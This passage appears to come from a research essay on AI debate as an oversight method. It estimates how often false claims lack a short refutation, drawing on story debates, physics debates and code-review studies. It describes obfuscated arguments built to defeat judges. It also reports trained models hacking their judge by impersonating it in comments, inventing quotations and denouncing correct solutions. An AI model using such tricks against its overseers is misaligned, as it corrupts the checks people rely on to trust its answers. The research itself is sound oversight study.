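| 0% | 32% | 64% |
| 5% | 24% | 55% |
| 10% | 15% | 40% |

Chance adds more uncertainty. With about 24 errors in 154 debates, the long-run error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 22%, so even the simplest version of the estimate ranges from 21% to 44%.

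The 17% figure probably subtracts too much for faulty questions. A ceiling of 92.5% implies that faulty questions caused about 12 errors in 154 debates, but Michael and colleagues attributed only three errors to a bad question. Subtracting only those three gives a share of about 27%. Judges can also be marked right on a faulty question. One question asked for the specialties of a Red Doctor and a Green Doctor, which the story makes clear are medicine and surgery. The judge could choose only "Blood, Brain" or "Unknown", and was marked right for choosing "Unknown".

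### Evidence that judges were not just guessing

Several of Michael and colleagues' results fit poorly with the idea that the errors came from guesses on a fixed set of unanswerable questions. The two most accurate judges got all 36 of their debates right. If each debate had a 16% chance of error, a given set of 36 would be error-free only about once in 500 tries. The researchers singled out these judges after seeing the results, so the perfect record is less surprising than that, but it still suggests that a good judge could settle more of the questions than the average judge did.

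Judges were also right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident. A judge who has seen nothing decisive should report a probability near 50%, and the scoring rule rewarded this. These errors therefore look more like cases where the judge believed a bad argument than cases where the judge saw nothing decisive.

Repeated debates on the same question provide a further test. If 32% of questions were coin flips and the rest were certain, a repeat would usually have the same result, and the variance of the outcome would average 0.08 within a question, against 0.13 across all debates. Michael and colleagues measured 0.15 within questions, which suggests that the result depended more on who was debating and judging than on the question. The measurement is rough because they held only about 1.45 debates per question.

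They also went through the lost debates and labelled what had gone wrong. Their percentages fit a total of 24 errors, and an error could have several labels:

| What went wrong | Errors (out of 24) |
|---|---|
| Honest debater failed to present important evidence | 11 |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 9 |
| Dishonest debater played to a false intuition | 7 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 |
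| Honest debater did not respond to the opponent | 5 |
| Judge misread the question | 4 |
| Question or official answer was faulty | 3 |
| Judge decided on superficial behaviour | 3 |
| Question turned on slight differences in meaning | 2 |
| Judge changed sides and stopped at once | 2 |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 2 |
| Honest debater said something false and got caught | 2 |
| Right answer was only implicit in the story | 1 |
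| Debate was hard to follow | 1 |

The two most common labels describe a refutation that existed but that the judge never saw or didn't notice. The labels closest to a missing refutation are those for slight differences in meaning and for an implicit answer. Together, these last two cover at most 3 of the 154 debates, or 2%. If judges guessed on such questions, they would have got about as many right as wrong, which brings the share to about 4%.

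That figure is probably too low. Michael and colleagues had no label for "no short refutation existed", so they may have labelled such cases as something else. A researcher who knows the answer and can read the whole story may also see decisive evidence where a judge would see two competing readings. If the seven errors that involved a false intuition also lacked a short refutation, the total would rise to at most 10 errors and the share to 13%.

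The human and model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment show the same weakness in estimates based on error rates. The human judges were wrong 12% of the time, which implies a share of 24%. The model judges were wrong 24% of the time on questions from the same pool, which implies 49%. The share can differ somewhat between judges, because a weak judge may fail to follow some refutations that a stronger judge would accept. But a doubling more likely means that the models often misjudged questions that a short extract could settle. They could usually answer the questions when given the full story, getting 92.5% right.

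For these stories, the share could be anywhere from about 4% to 32%, and the repeated debates and labelled errors suggest it is in the lower half of that range. It could exceed 32% only if judges often reached the right answer without seeing anything decisive. A judge did this at least once in the published transcripts. In a debate about Pashkov between two copies of GPT-4, both debaters kept quoting the same few lines, and the judge called the exchange circular before choosing the right answer with 65% confidence.

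### Which questions were missing

The questions in these debates had already been through several filters. Some raised the share of questions that turn on claims with no short refutation, and others lowered it. Pang and colleagues removed about 12% of the original questions because readers found them unclear or could not agree on an answer. Many of these probably turned on claims with no short refutation, since readers who had the whole story could not settle them. Michael and colleagues lowered the share further by keeping only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly.

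Choosing HARD questions and dropping those that a sentence or two would answer should raise the share of questions that turn on claims that cannot be briefly refuted. The second filter was probably weak, because readers agreed little about how much text was needed to answer a question. Michael and colleagues warned GPT-4 in its instructions that a single quotation might still settle some of the questions.

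By a rough calculation, the filters could have either raised or lowered the share of questions without a short refutation. In about 19% of the ratings in the HARD half, the rater judged that a sentence or two is enough. If such questions made up 19% of the HARD half and all had short refutations, adding them back would reduce a share of 32% to 26%, and a share of 4% to 3%. If all the unclear questions lacked a short refutation, adding them back would raise 32% to 40%, and 4% to 15%. With the 4% estimate, most of the questions without a short refutation would then be ones the test makers discarded as unclear, which someone supervising real work cannot do.

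The experimenters assigned each dishonest debater a wrong answer to defend, usually the most tempting of three. A system that chose its own lies could look beyond three candidates for a false answer with no short refutation, so the share for freely chosen lies could be higher.

Stories also make the evidence unusually easy to handle, because all of it is in one text that both debaters have read. Michael and colleagues saw little sign of the obfuscated arguments that had been a problem in OpenAI's physics debates. They caution that a few quotations may not capture expert intuition as they can a plot. Their own debates could not have shown this problem, because the answer to every question was in a text of about 28,000 characters.

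### When the judge can see everything

More recent experiments have moved away from hiding the source from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, one model (the proposer) writes a solution to a problem, and another (the critic) assesses whether it is correct and explains why. A weaker model is given the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is right. The consultancy version has no critic, and the proposer defends its own solution. Neither version requires a model to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

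The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Some judges were far weaker than the debaters. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The main measure was macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

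Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, and had no measurable effect for the other two. In those three pairs, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions, and the critic often gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program failed.

Unlike the stories, the programming tasks make it possible to distinguish judge error from missing refutations. A program counts as wrong if it fails at least one test, and the input from that test is enough to refute the claim that the program is correct. Few false claims should therefore lack a *short* refutation, unless the inputs are very long or the program is hard to trace. Judges still made mistakes, and adding a critic didn't help for two of the three pairs tested on code. An estimate based on judge error would have implied that a substantial share of the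 questions for those pairs had no short refutation.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* traces the failures to the critics and judges. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked less for themselves when they had a critic. In a review of correct verdicts from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result weakens the assumption that judges err only when they have nothing to check.

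Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. That makes sense if one failing input or one inconsistent grid is enough to expose a false claim. The result provides little evidence about false claims that can be exposed only through a chain of answers, such as the wrong prime count.

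The puzzles are a less certain case than the programs. The critic can point to a single square of the grid if a proposed rule fails on one of the examples, but if a wrong rule fits every example, the critic can only argue that another rule is more natural, and the judge has to weigh the two rules. The experiment did not count how many wrong answers were of each kind, so the puzzles give no figure for the share either.

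Other recent work also suggests that error rates depend heavily on who is checking. Engels and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of oversight game, including debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given gap in ability, but that success fell in all of them as the supervised system became stronger.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a setting closer to consultancy, in which one person questions one model. In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks some of its requirements at random. Suppose there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks one. The refutation is a line or two long, but 20 random checks will find the broken requirement only one time in five. An opponent who knew about the conflict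 could point to it immediately.

In their protocol, a single failed check rejects the claim, so the organiser's own mistakes matter too. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a schedule with no conflicts passes all 20 checks only about 67% of the time. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on difficult science and general-knowledge questions, with a second model as the organiser. For some pairs of models but not others, the answers that passed without revision were more accurate than the rest. No people took part, so the 98% is an illustration, and nobody yet knows how reliably a human judge would carry out such checks.

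## Physics debates in which false arguments could not be refuted

In the story experiments, an honest debater could win by finding and quoting the right sentence. A physics problem has no text to search, so the debater has to explain the answer to someone who may not know the concepts. Barnes and colleagues also tried debates over hidden texts, but they settled on physics because its concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to a lay judge, and they thought debate had to overcome that difficulty.

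The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater fills the space that the ice took up below the surface. Two people who knew physics well debated each question, one defending the right answer and the other a clearly worse one.

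The judges were crowdworkers who knew little physics. Many were inattentive at first, so Barnes and Christiano introduced a screening test. They accepted people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

Early debates did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team's target was 90% accuracy within ten minutes. The researchers then mostly debated among themselves and changed the rules whenever they found a way for the dishonest side to avoid losing.

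### Tricks that better rules could stop

Some of these problems had a remedy. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, which makes the water spill over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and its air. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but this doesn't raise the water level, because the ice and air together displace no more than before. The dishonest debater switched to whichever meaning helped defend the claim being challenged, and the honest debater struggled to explain this in 250 characters.

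Barnes and colleagues responded with *cross-examination*, which gives the honest debater evidence that a claim is false when the debate would otherwise lack it. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, and the copy doesn't know which claim is now under attack. If the copy sticks to one meaning, one of the claims is false, and if it gives different answers, the honest debater can quote the contradiction to the judge. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could stand in for the copy.

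### A flaw that neither debater can find

Cross-examination works when the dishonest debater is avoiding a commitment, but it doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, because the debater can commit to every step without knowing which one is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano published obfuscated arguments on three physics questions, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree with a false answer at the top. The answers to the subquestions below it are together supposed to imply the top answer, and further subquestions support those answers. Somewhere in the tree, a supporting answer is wrong or a step does not follow.

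Suppose a dishonest debater argues that a melting ice cube raises the water level, using a tree of claims about the forces on different parts of the ice. The honest debater knows the tree must contain an error, because a floating object displaces its own weight in water, but can't tell from this principle which claim is wrong. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaws in their trees except by examining every node, and at the early branches they could not tell which half contained the mistake. A reader of their post noticed that in the ball problem, the honest debater had spread the doubt evenly over the parts of the argument, like someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

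*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, likewise says that the opponent of such an argument can do no better than guess at random. Under one of the rules that Barnes described on the podcast AXRP in 2021, debaters lose a small part of their score for choosing the next claim to examine. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is regains those points by exposing it, but one who is guessing usually doesn't. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* says that a dishonest debater can use obfuscated arguments to force a draw. Barnes worried about draws as much as losses, because a method that keeps producing draws is unusable.

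### Honest arguments looked much the same

The judge can't distrust an argument just for being long, because the honest arguments were long too. One had around 30 nodes with less than half of its tree written out. Another, about icebergs, had more than 20 with only one branch finished. Its author expected the honest side to lose if the judge ruled on a particular node, and thought that part of the argument needed restructuring to cover gravity and buoyancy in both water and air.

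Single steps were also hard to judge. In the 30-node example, the largest disagreement at the end of a branch was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. Barnes and Christiano used a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Under a logarithmic rule, an honest debater who says 99.9% would score slightly better than a dishonest one who says 96% if the claim is true, but much worse if it is false. The judge would therefore have to be about 98.9% sure of the claim before favouring the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano report that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident, which they think is probably unreasonable to expect.

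Even 99% confidence in every step leaves a lot of doubt about the whole argument. If each of 30 steps has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. For 60 steps, roughly the minimum for the full tree, it is 55%. To be 90% sure of a 30-step argument, the judge would need about 99.65% confidence in each step. The odds are better if the steps share assumptions, so that errors tend to occur together, or if the conclusion can hold despite some errors.

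Checking a few steps helps only a little. Suppose a judge thinks a 30-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one flaw. If the judge checks ten steps at random and finds nothing wrong, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 60%.

Barnes and Christiano also considered whether obfuscated arguments are detectable because they don't match how the debater reached a belief. But honest debaters often use intuitions and shortcuts to solve a problem, then have to build a different argument that a layperson can follow.

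### How strong the evidence is

Barnes and Christiano claim that, for all the physics questions they had been studying, it is possible, "as far as we can tell", to construct obfuscated arguments that can't be distinguished from honest ones. They don't say how many questions they studied or how often such arguments fooled judges, and they report no controlled comparison between debates with and without obfuscated arguments.

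The team wrote a number of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a person could get good at producing them with practice. But Barnes said on AXRP that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this". When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically", so a fresh expert might find some of them. According to the same answer, AI systems might be better than people at producing such arguments.

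Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from these experiments. They write that obfuscation "emerged naturally", and infer that debaters are likely to use it in some settings. But the people in the experiments were deliberately looking for ways to defeat the rules, so their examples are better evidence that a determined debater can produce such arguments than that a system would do so without being asked.

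### Ordinary questions and deliberately hard arguments

If Barnes and Christiano are right, the number of hard-to-refute claims depends on whether somebody is trying to create them. The *ordinary share* is the share of questions that depend on an unrefutable claim when people argue for their answers in the usual way. The *adversarial share* is the same measure when a dishonest debater chooses the argument hardest to refute.

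The ice cube question would probably not count towards the ordinary share, because a physicist can defend the right answer in a few sentences. In a debate, it could still depend on a long tree of claims that the honest side can't refute. Barnes and colleagues' rules made this easier, because they counted an unrefuted argument as correct. As a precaution, the researchers also let the dishonest debater choose which disputed point to pursue.

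The difference between the two shares could be large. If a share *a* of questions turn on an unrefutable claim anyway, and a dishonest debater can make a share *b* of the rest turn on one, the adversarial share is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *b*. With *a* at 4%, the low estimate from the story debates, the adversarial share is about 14% if *b* is 10% and 52% if *b* is 50%. Barnes and Christiano's claim, taken literally, makes the adversarial share 100% for the questions they studied. But they had looked for questions with no simple, decisive argument for the right answer, so the share may be much lower for physics questions in general.

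A dishonest debater can make an easy question hard by stalling, even when the honest debater knows how to answer every objection. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes misleading arguments that look plausible and take a long time to rebut, so the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression. If the dishonest debater raises ten such arguments and each takes three rounds to answer, the honest debater needs 30 extra rounds. Allowing more rounds would solve this problem, but it helps much less with an obfuscated argument, because the honest debater doesn't know where to use them.

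A short honest argument gives some protection. The two answers can't both be right, so a judge who can check the whole argument can accept its conclusion and ignore the opponent's tree. The adversarial share should therefore be lowest where correct answers have short justifications that a layperson can verify.

### Showing that an error would be easy to find

When the honest argument is too long for the judge to check in full, the honest debater can still try to show that the opponent would have found any error in it. With RSA-2048, the honest debater can reply that a mistake in the proof of a primality test would be much easier to find than a factor. The opponent's failure to find a mistake is then evidence for the proof, while the honest side's failure to find a factor is only weak evidence against it.

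Barnes and Christiano see several ways this reply can fail in other debates. Errors in the honest argument may be hard to find, or the honest debater may not know whether they would be. The debater may also know that errors would be easy to find but be unable to explain why to the judge.

A reader suggested holding a separate debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that the reasons for suspicion may be hard to justify. An expert who has solved many physics problems may only be able to say that one approach feels messy and another clean. On AXRP, Barnes said she might be suspicious of a complicated argument about mechanics because arguments about energy are generally simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea which kinds of argument are reasonable. A separate debate is therefore likely to work best when the judge already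 knows something about the field and so needs the least help.

### Whether trained models produce such arguments

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether models trained through debate start producing obfuscated arguments unprompted. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model to play both the solver and the critic on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When they trained the solver without a critic, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at about 74.7%, versus 72.6% without one.

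The debaters learned much cruder tricks than obfuscated arguments. The critic quibbled over ambiguous wording in the problems, and when the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solver, which a judge can refute by looking at the solution. Before the researchers limited the length of critiques, the critic also won almost every debate by writing very long ones, because the judge favoured longer text.

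*Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which the critic learned to denounce correct solutions in harsh language, sometimes after first agreeing with them. As a result, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

These results are weak evidence that models won't learn to obfuscate, because the models had easier ways to win. Barnes and Christiano saw something similar in free-form debates between people, where obfuscated arguments were less clearly useful to dishonest debaters because they could already rely on ambiguity and changing the subject. Obfuscation may become worthwhile only when the rules and the judge are good enough to defeat simpler tricks. Mathematics may also be a poor place to look for obfuscation, since Barnes and colleagues were fairly confident that debate would work for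 formal mathematics and chose their physics problems to study less precise reasoning.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on questions about the *QuALITY* stories, using prover-estimator debate, the protocol meant to prevent obfuscation. The models barely learned. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate from a larger model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou could not test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation, because they kept the debates shallow to save computing power and did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws. They propose running that test once the training works.

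## Code review: how many review questions a failing test could settle

In code review, a colleague checks a programmer's proposed change before it joins the shared code. The questions arise in ordinary work, and reviewers record their objections, whereas the questions in the story and physics debates came from researchers looking for hard cases.

### What would refute each kind of claim

Reviewers argue about more than whether a program gives the right output. Four common claims about a change call for different kinds of refutation:

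| Claim about the change | What would refute it | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| It behaves correctly | An input that gives a wrong result | Whether the result really is wrong |
| It is secure | A working attack | Whether a real attacker would have the access that the attack needs |
| It is fast enough under heavy use | A measurement | Whether the simulated use is realistic |
| It is easy to maintain | Often no single exhibit | How the program will need to change, and who will change it |

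The opposite claims, such as "there is a security hole in here somewhere", fall under the burden of proof rule, so the reviewer has to demonstrate the attack.

Some wrong behaviour is also hard to reproduce. A program that does several things at once may fail only when two of them happen in a particular order, so the same input may crash it on one run and not on the next.

Complaints about maintainability vary the most in how easily they can be checked. If a project requires a description of every public function, a reviewer can quote the rule and point to a function without a description. A reviewer who says that a change repeats existing code can show both copies. But the claim that a module should be split in two depends on a guess about how people will want to change it over the next few years, which can't be checked by reading the code.

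A reasonable time limit for the judge in code review is ten minutes per question, the target in the physics debates, and the judge should be able to run the program on any input a debater names.

### What reviewers object to

For *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) observed nine reviews at a company that makes engineering design software, recorded the discussions, and collected the written findings from 23 reviews by students. They called a finding a *functional defect* if it could make the program fail when it runs, and an *evolvability defect* if it made the code harder to understand or change, more error-prone, or less compliant with standards. They counted unclear cases as functional. To test the finer categories of evolvability defect, the second author independently classified 95 findings and agreed with the first on 82%.

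About three quarters of the findings were evolvability defects. Mäntylä and Lassenius were testing a suggestion by Siy and Votta, who found 60% evolvability defects, 18% functional defects and 22% false alarms in a study of 130 code inspections. Without the false alarms, evolvability defects make up 77% of Siy and Votta's findings, the same share as in the company reviews.

Later research looked at the lighter kind of review that most programmers now do, leaving comments in an online tool. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classified over 1,400 changes made to code under review in two open-source projects, and found a similar split. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird randomly sampled 200 review discussions at Microsoft, containing 570 comments. Of these, 165 suggested improvements that had nothing to do with correctness, and 78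 concerned defects. Many of the others were questions about what a change was for, or answers to them.

| Source | What it counted | Functional | Not functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, company | Findings, without false alarms | 23% | 77% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, students | Findings, without false alarms | 15% | 85% |
| *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* | Changes made during review | 25% | 75% |
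| Bacchelli and Bird | Comments on defects or improvements | 32% | 68% |

Most of the functional findings probably had a short refutation. At Microsoft, 65 of the defect comments were about logic, such as a wrong condition in an "if" statement, and an input that triggers the condition would show the error. Only five were about security. Mäntylä and Lassenius found some larger defects that nobody could trace to a few lines of code, such as a partly finished feature. A reviewer could still show that the feature was unfinished by trying it in a case it didn't cover.

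Many of the other findings, which made up between 68% and 85% of the total, could be briefly refuted because they were about things a reviewer could simply point to. About a tenth of the evolvability defects that Mäntylä and Lassenius recorded were layout problems such as bad indentation, and between a third and a half concerned names, comments and other documentation. The rest concerned the structure of the code, including whether a different approach would have been better. Counting only these structural defects as findings that depend on claims nobody could briefly refute gives a share of 42% in the company reviews and 37% in the student reviews.

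The Microsoft comments allow a similar correction. Of the 165 suggested improvements, 55 were about removing unnecessary or unused code. If a reviewer wrongly says that nothing uses a function, one line that calls it refutes the claim. Counting these 55 comments as briefly refutable lowers the share without a short refutation from 68% to 45%. If the 58 comments on better coding practices could also be settled by citing a guideline, only the 52 on readability would remain, and the share would fall to 21%.

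These samples also leave out many errors that a failing input could expose. The company's programmers and the students had tested their code before review, so they had already fixed some functional defects. Mäntylä and Lassenius think this explains why functional defects were more common in another data set, where the code had passed only minimal tests.

Reviewers also miss problems. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey of 873 programmers, finding defects was the most popular reason for doing reviews, but respondents said it required the most understanding of the change. One senior developer described reviewers who commented on formatting and missed security problems. Review comments therefore overrepresent problems that are easy to notice, and they can't show how many of the missed ones had a short refutation.

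### Why comments are a poor guide to approvals

An oversight question is more likely to be "should this change go in?" than "is this comment right?" A change can get ten comments about naming and one about a bug that deletes customers' files. In that case, over 90% of the comments are about maintainability, but the decision depends on the bug, and one failing input is enough to settle it.

The nine company reviews produced 388 findings, or about 43 per review. About 20% were functional, an average of nearly nine functional defects per review. The changes were large, up to 5,000 lines, and the defects may have been concentrated in a few of them. But if most of the changes had at least one functional defect, a failing input would have been enough to send each of those back, even though 77% of the genuine findings did not concern the program's behavior.

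Smaller changes get fewer comments, so this effect is weaker for them. If each finding has an independent 25% chance of being functional, a change with four findings has a 68% chance of including at least one functional finding, compared with 25% for a change with one finding.

The author can then fix the bugs and submit the change again. If only design complaints remain, the second decision may depend on a claim that nobody can briefly refute. The share of affected questions therefore depends on whether we count first submissions or final decisions.

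Some review comments don't affect the decision. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports that developers discarded between 7% and 35% of review comments. It also found that between 10% and 22% of changes made during review did not come from an explicit comment, so counting comments misses some of what developers thought they had to fix.

### Code that passes its tests and still gets rejected

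METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) comes much closer to measuring approvals. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The paper uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI system reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and hidden tests then check the result.

METR asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review AI-written changes (pull requests, or PRs) to three projects. The changes came from five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, that had each attempted the same 95 problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. They either accepted each change or asked for further work, and gave their main reason.

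Of the 475 attempts, 265 passed the tests, or about 56%. The share that maintainers would have merged was on average 35 percentage points lower, at about 21%. The attempts therefore fall into three groups:

- About 44% failed the tests.
- About 35% passed the tests, but the maintainers would not have merged them.
- About 21% passed the tests and the maintainers would have merged them.

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a change that had passed the test. The first was that the change didn't fix the problem or had a bug, which a new failing input would usually show. The second was that it broke other code, which a reviewer could show by running the broken part. The third was poor code quality, which a reviewer may not be able to show with a single piece of evidence. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR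 attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, which a better test could have caught.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. All 47 passed the tests, so the tests could not settle the disagreements between the original decisions and the new ones. Because the sample is small, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 46%.

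METR thinks reviewers' personal judgement partly explains why maintainers rejected some human-written changes that their projects had already merged. The maintainers rated about 85% of these changes as at least 80% of the way to being ready, so they must have rejected at least 17% of the changes despite considering them nearly ready. Some of these rejections may have had a short justification that the original reviewer missed. Others may reflect standards that have changed since the project merged the code.

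METR adjusts for this by reporting the models' scores relative to the 68%, which reduces the gap between passing the tests and being merged from 35 to 24 percentage points. This adjustment makes sense for comparing models with people, but it removes some of the disagreements that matter here. If two competent maintainers disagree about a change and neither can point to anything that settles it, an AI debate about the same change may not settle it either.

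### When one short objection is enough

METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller study from the year before, suggests that a rejection rarely depends on judgement alone. Researchers gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. The researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and considered none ready to merge. The four attempts that had passed the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of work on average.

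The researchers recorded every type of problem they saw, not just the main one:

| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (of 11) | Changes that passed (of 4) | Short exhibit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 | A failing input |
| Too few tests | 10 | 4 | A major part with no test |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 | 3 | A line that breaks a rule |
| Other problems of quality | 7 | 2 | Often none |

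Most of the changes also had missing or poor documentation, which a reviewer could show by pointing to an undocumented function.

All 11 changes that failed the tests had a problem with their main function, and all four that passed had too few tests. So a reviewer could have justified rejecting any of the 15 with a short piece of evidence, even though nine of them also had vaguer problems. Because the sample is only 15 changes, the true share that depend on a claim with no short refutation could still be as high as about 20%. Both projects also have strict standards, and pointing out missing tests or documentation would not justify rejecting a change in a project that doesn't require them.

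In the 2026 study, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any. The maintainers also had no tools for checking formatting automatically. Both conditions removed objections that a reviewer could have supported with brief evidence, so the remaining rejections probably depended more on judgement than they would in an ordinary review.

A project can let the judge settle some of these questions by writing down its standards. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a test of whether maintainers would merge AI-written code, with criteria that include test quality, code style and whether a change stays within its intended scope. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the maintainers wrote a list of criteria for each task, which graders use alongside hidden tests. A debater can then point to a criterion and the lines that break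 it, instead of having to argue about good design in general.

Such lists take a long time to prepare, though. Cognition, an AI company, says the developers spent more than 40 hours on each task. Few teams would spend that long preparing to review one change. A list can also omit the most important objection, or include criteria such as "the code is easy to follow", which leave the judge to settle the same argument as before.

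### Better code may leave harder questions

Failing tests settle fewer review questions as models improve. In METR's 2026 study, the oldest model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed the tests on 65 of the 95 problems (68%), while the newest, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, failed on 32 (34%). About twice as many decisions therefore depended on something other than the tests supplied with the problems for the newest model as for the oldest.

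METR found that the main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus was that many attempts that would have failed the tests now passed them but had poor code quality. Code quality also improved from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. If quality improves as fast as correctness, maintainers will accept more changes. If it lags behind, a larger share of reviews will be about design claims, which debate handles worst. METR notes that newer models might give different results.

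### When the test itself is wrong

A failing test is a good refutation only if the test checks the right thing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 (59.4%). OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the rate is probably lower among the other 362. But even if all 362 have no such faults, about 16% of the full set is faulty.

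The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. One test used a function named "get_annotation", which does not appear in the problem description, so a program could do everything the description asked for and still fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others.

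A debater could expose both of these tests quickly, because the judge would only have to check that the description doesn't mention the name or the two extra bugs. The failing test therefore doesn't settle the review question, but the argument about the test can be resolved briefly.

Other tests are harder to dispute briefly. OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the public set. A separate review of the same tasks, with five engineers on each, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

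The two reviews must have disagreed about at least 49 tasks, or about 7% of the benchmark. One reason may be that a description can leave out a requirement that a careful programmer would infer from the surrounding code. Whether that inference is reasonable can depend on how the whole project is written, and a judge may not have time to read enough of it. For some of these tasks, though, one of the reviews may simply have missed an obvious fault.

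The engineers also said that low-coverage tests, which an incomplete solution could pass, were the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks. These tests are less of a problem for debate, because a debater who knows what is missing can still refute a false claim by writing a new test that the solution fails.

A faulty test doesn't always reject good code, because the code may be wrong as well. METR's maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed tests across 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. METR didn't choose these changes at random, and even if it had, the true rate could be as high as 19% with a sample this small.

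### An estimate for code review

METR's 2026 study, in which the question is whether to merge an AI-written change as it stands, gives the best basis for an estimate. In 44% of attempts the code failed the tests, and the failure was a short refutation except where somebody could dispute the test. If every rejection of code that passed its tests turned on a claim with no short refutation, such claims would account for about 35% of the questions. That could rise to around 40% if disputes over tests were as common as the disagreements about SWE-bench Pro.

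The true share is probably lower, since some of those rejections were for bugs and some complaints about quality have a short exhibit. If half of the rejections were for quality and a third of those had no short exhibit, the share would be about 6%. One third is roughly the share of readability comments among the improvements suggested at Microsoft.

A range of 5% to 40% therefore seems reasonable for ordinary reviews of AI-written code. The share could be higher in adversarial reviews, because a dishonest debater could object to the design of every change that passes its tests, including the 21% that maintainers accepted. If nobody could briefly refute any of those objections, at least 56% of the questions would turn on claims of this kind.

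The estimate depends most on how many complaints about quality a reviewer can support with a written standard. If a reviewer could always do so, as in the 15 changes METR reviewed in 2025, the estimate would be close to zero apart from disputes over faulty tests. If a reviewer never could, and all the rejections were for quality, it would be at least 35%.

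## Scientific advice: errors visible in the paper and errors visible only in the data

A judge reviewing code can run the program, but a judge assessing scientific advice usually has only a published paper, and the evidence against that paper may not be in it.

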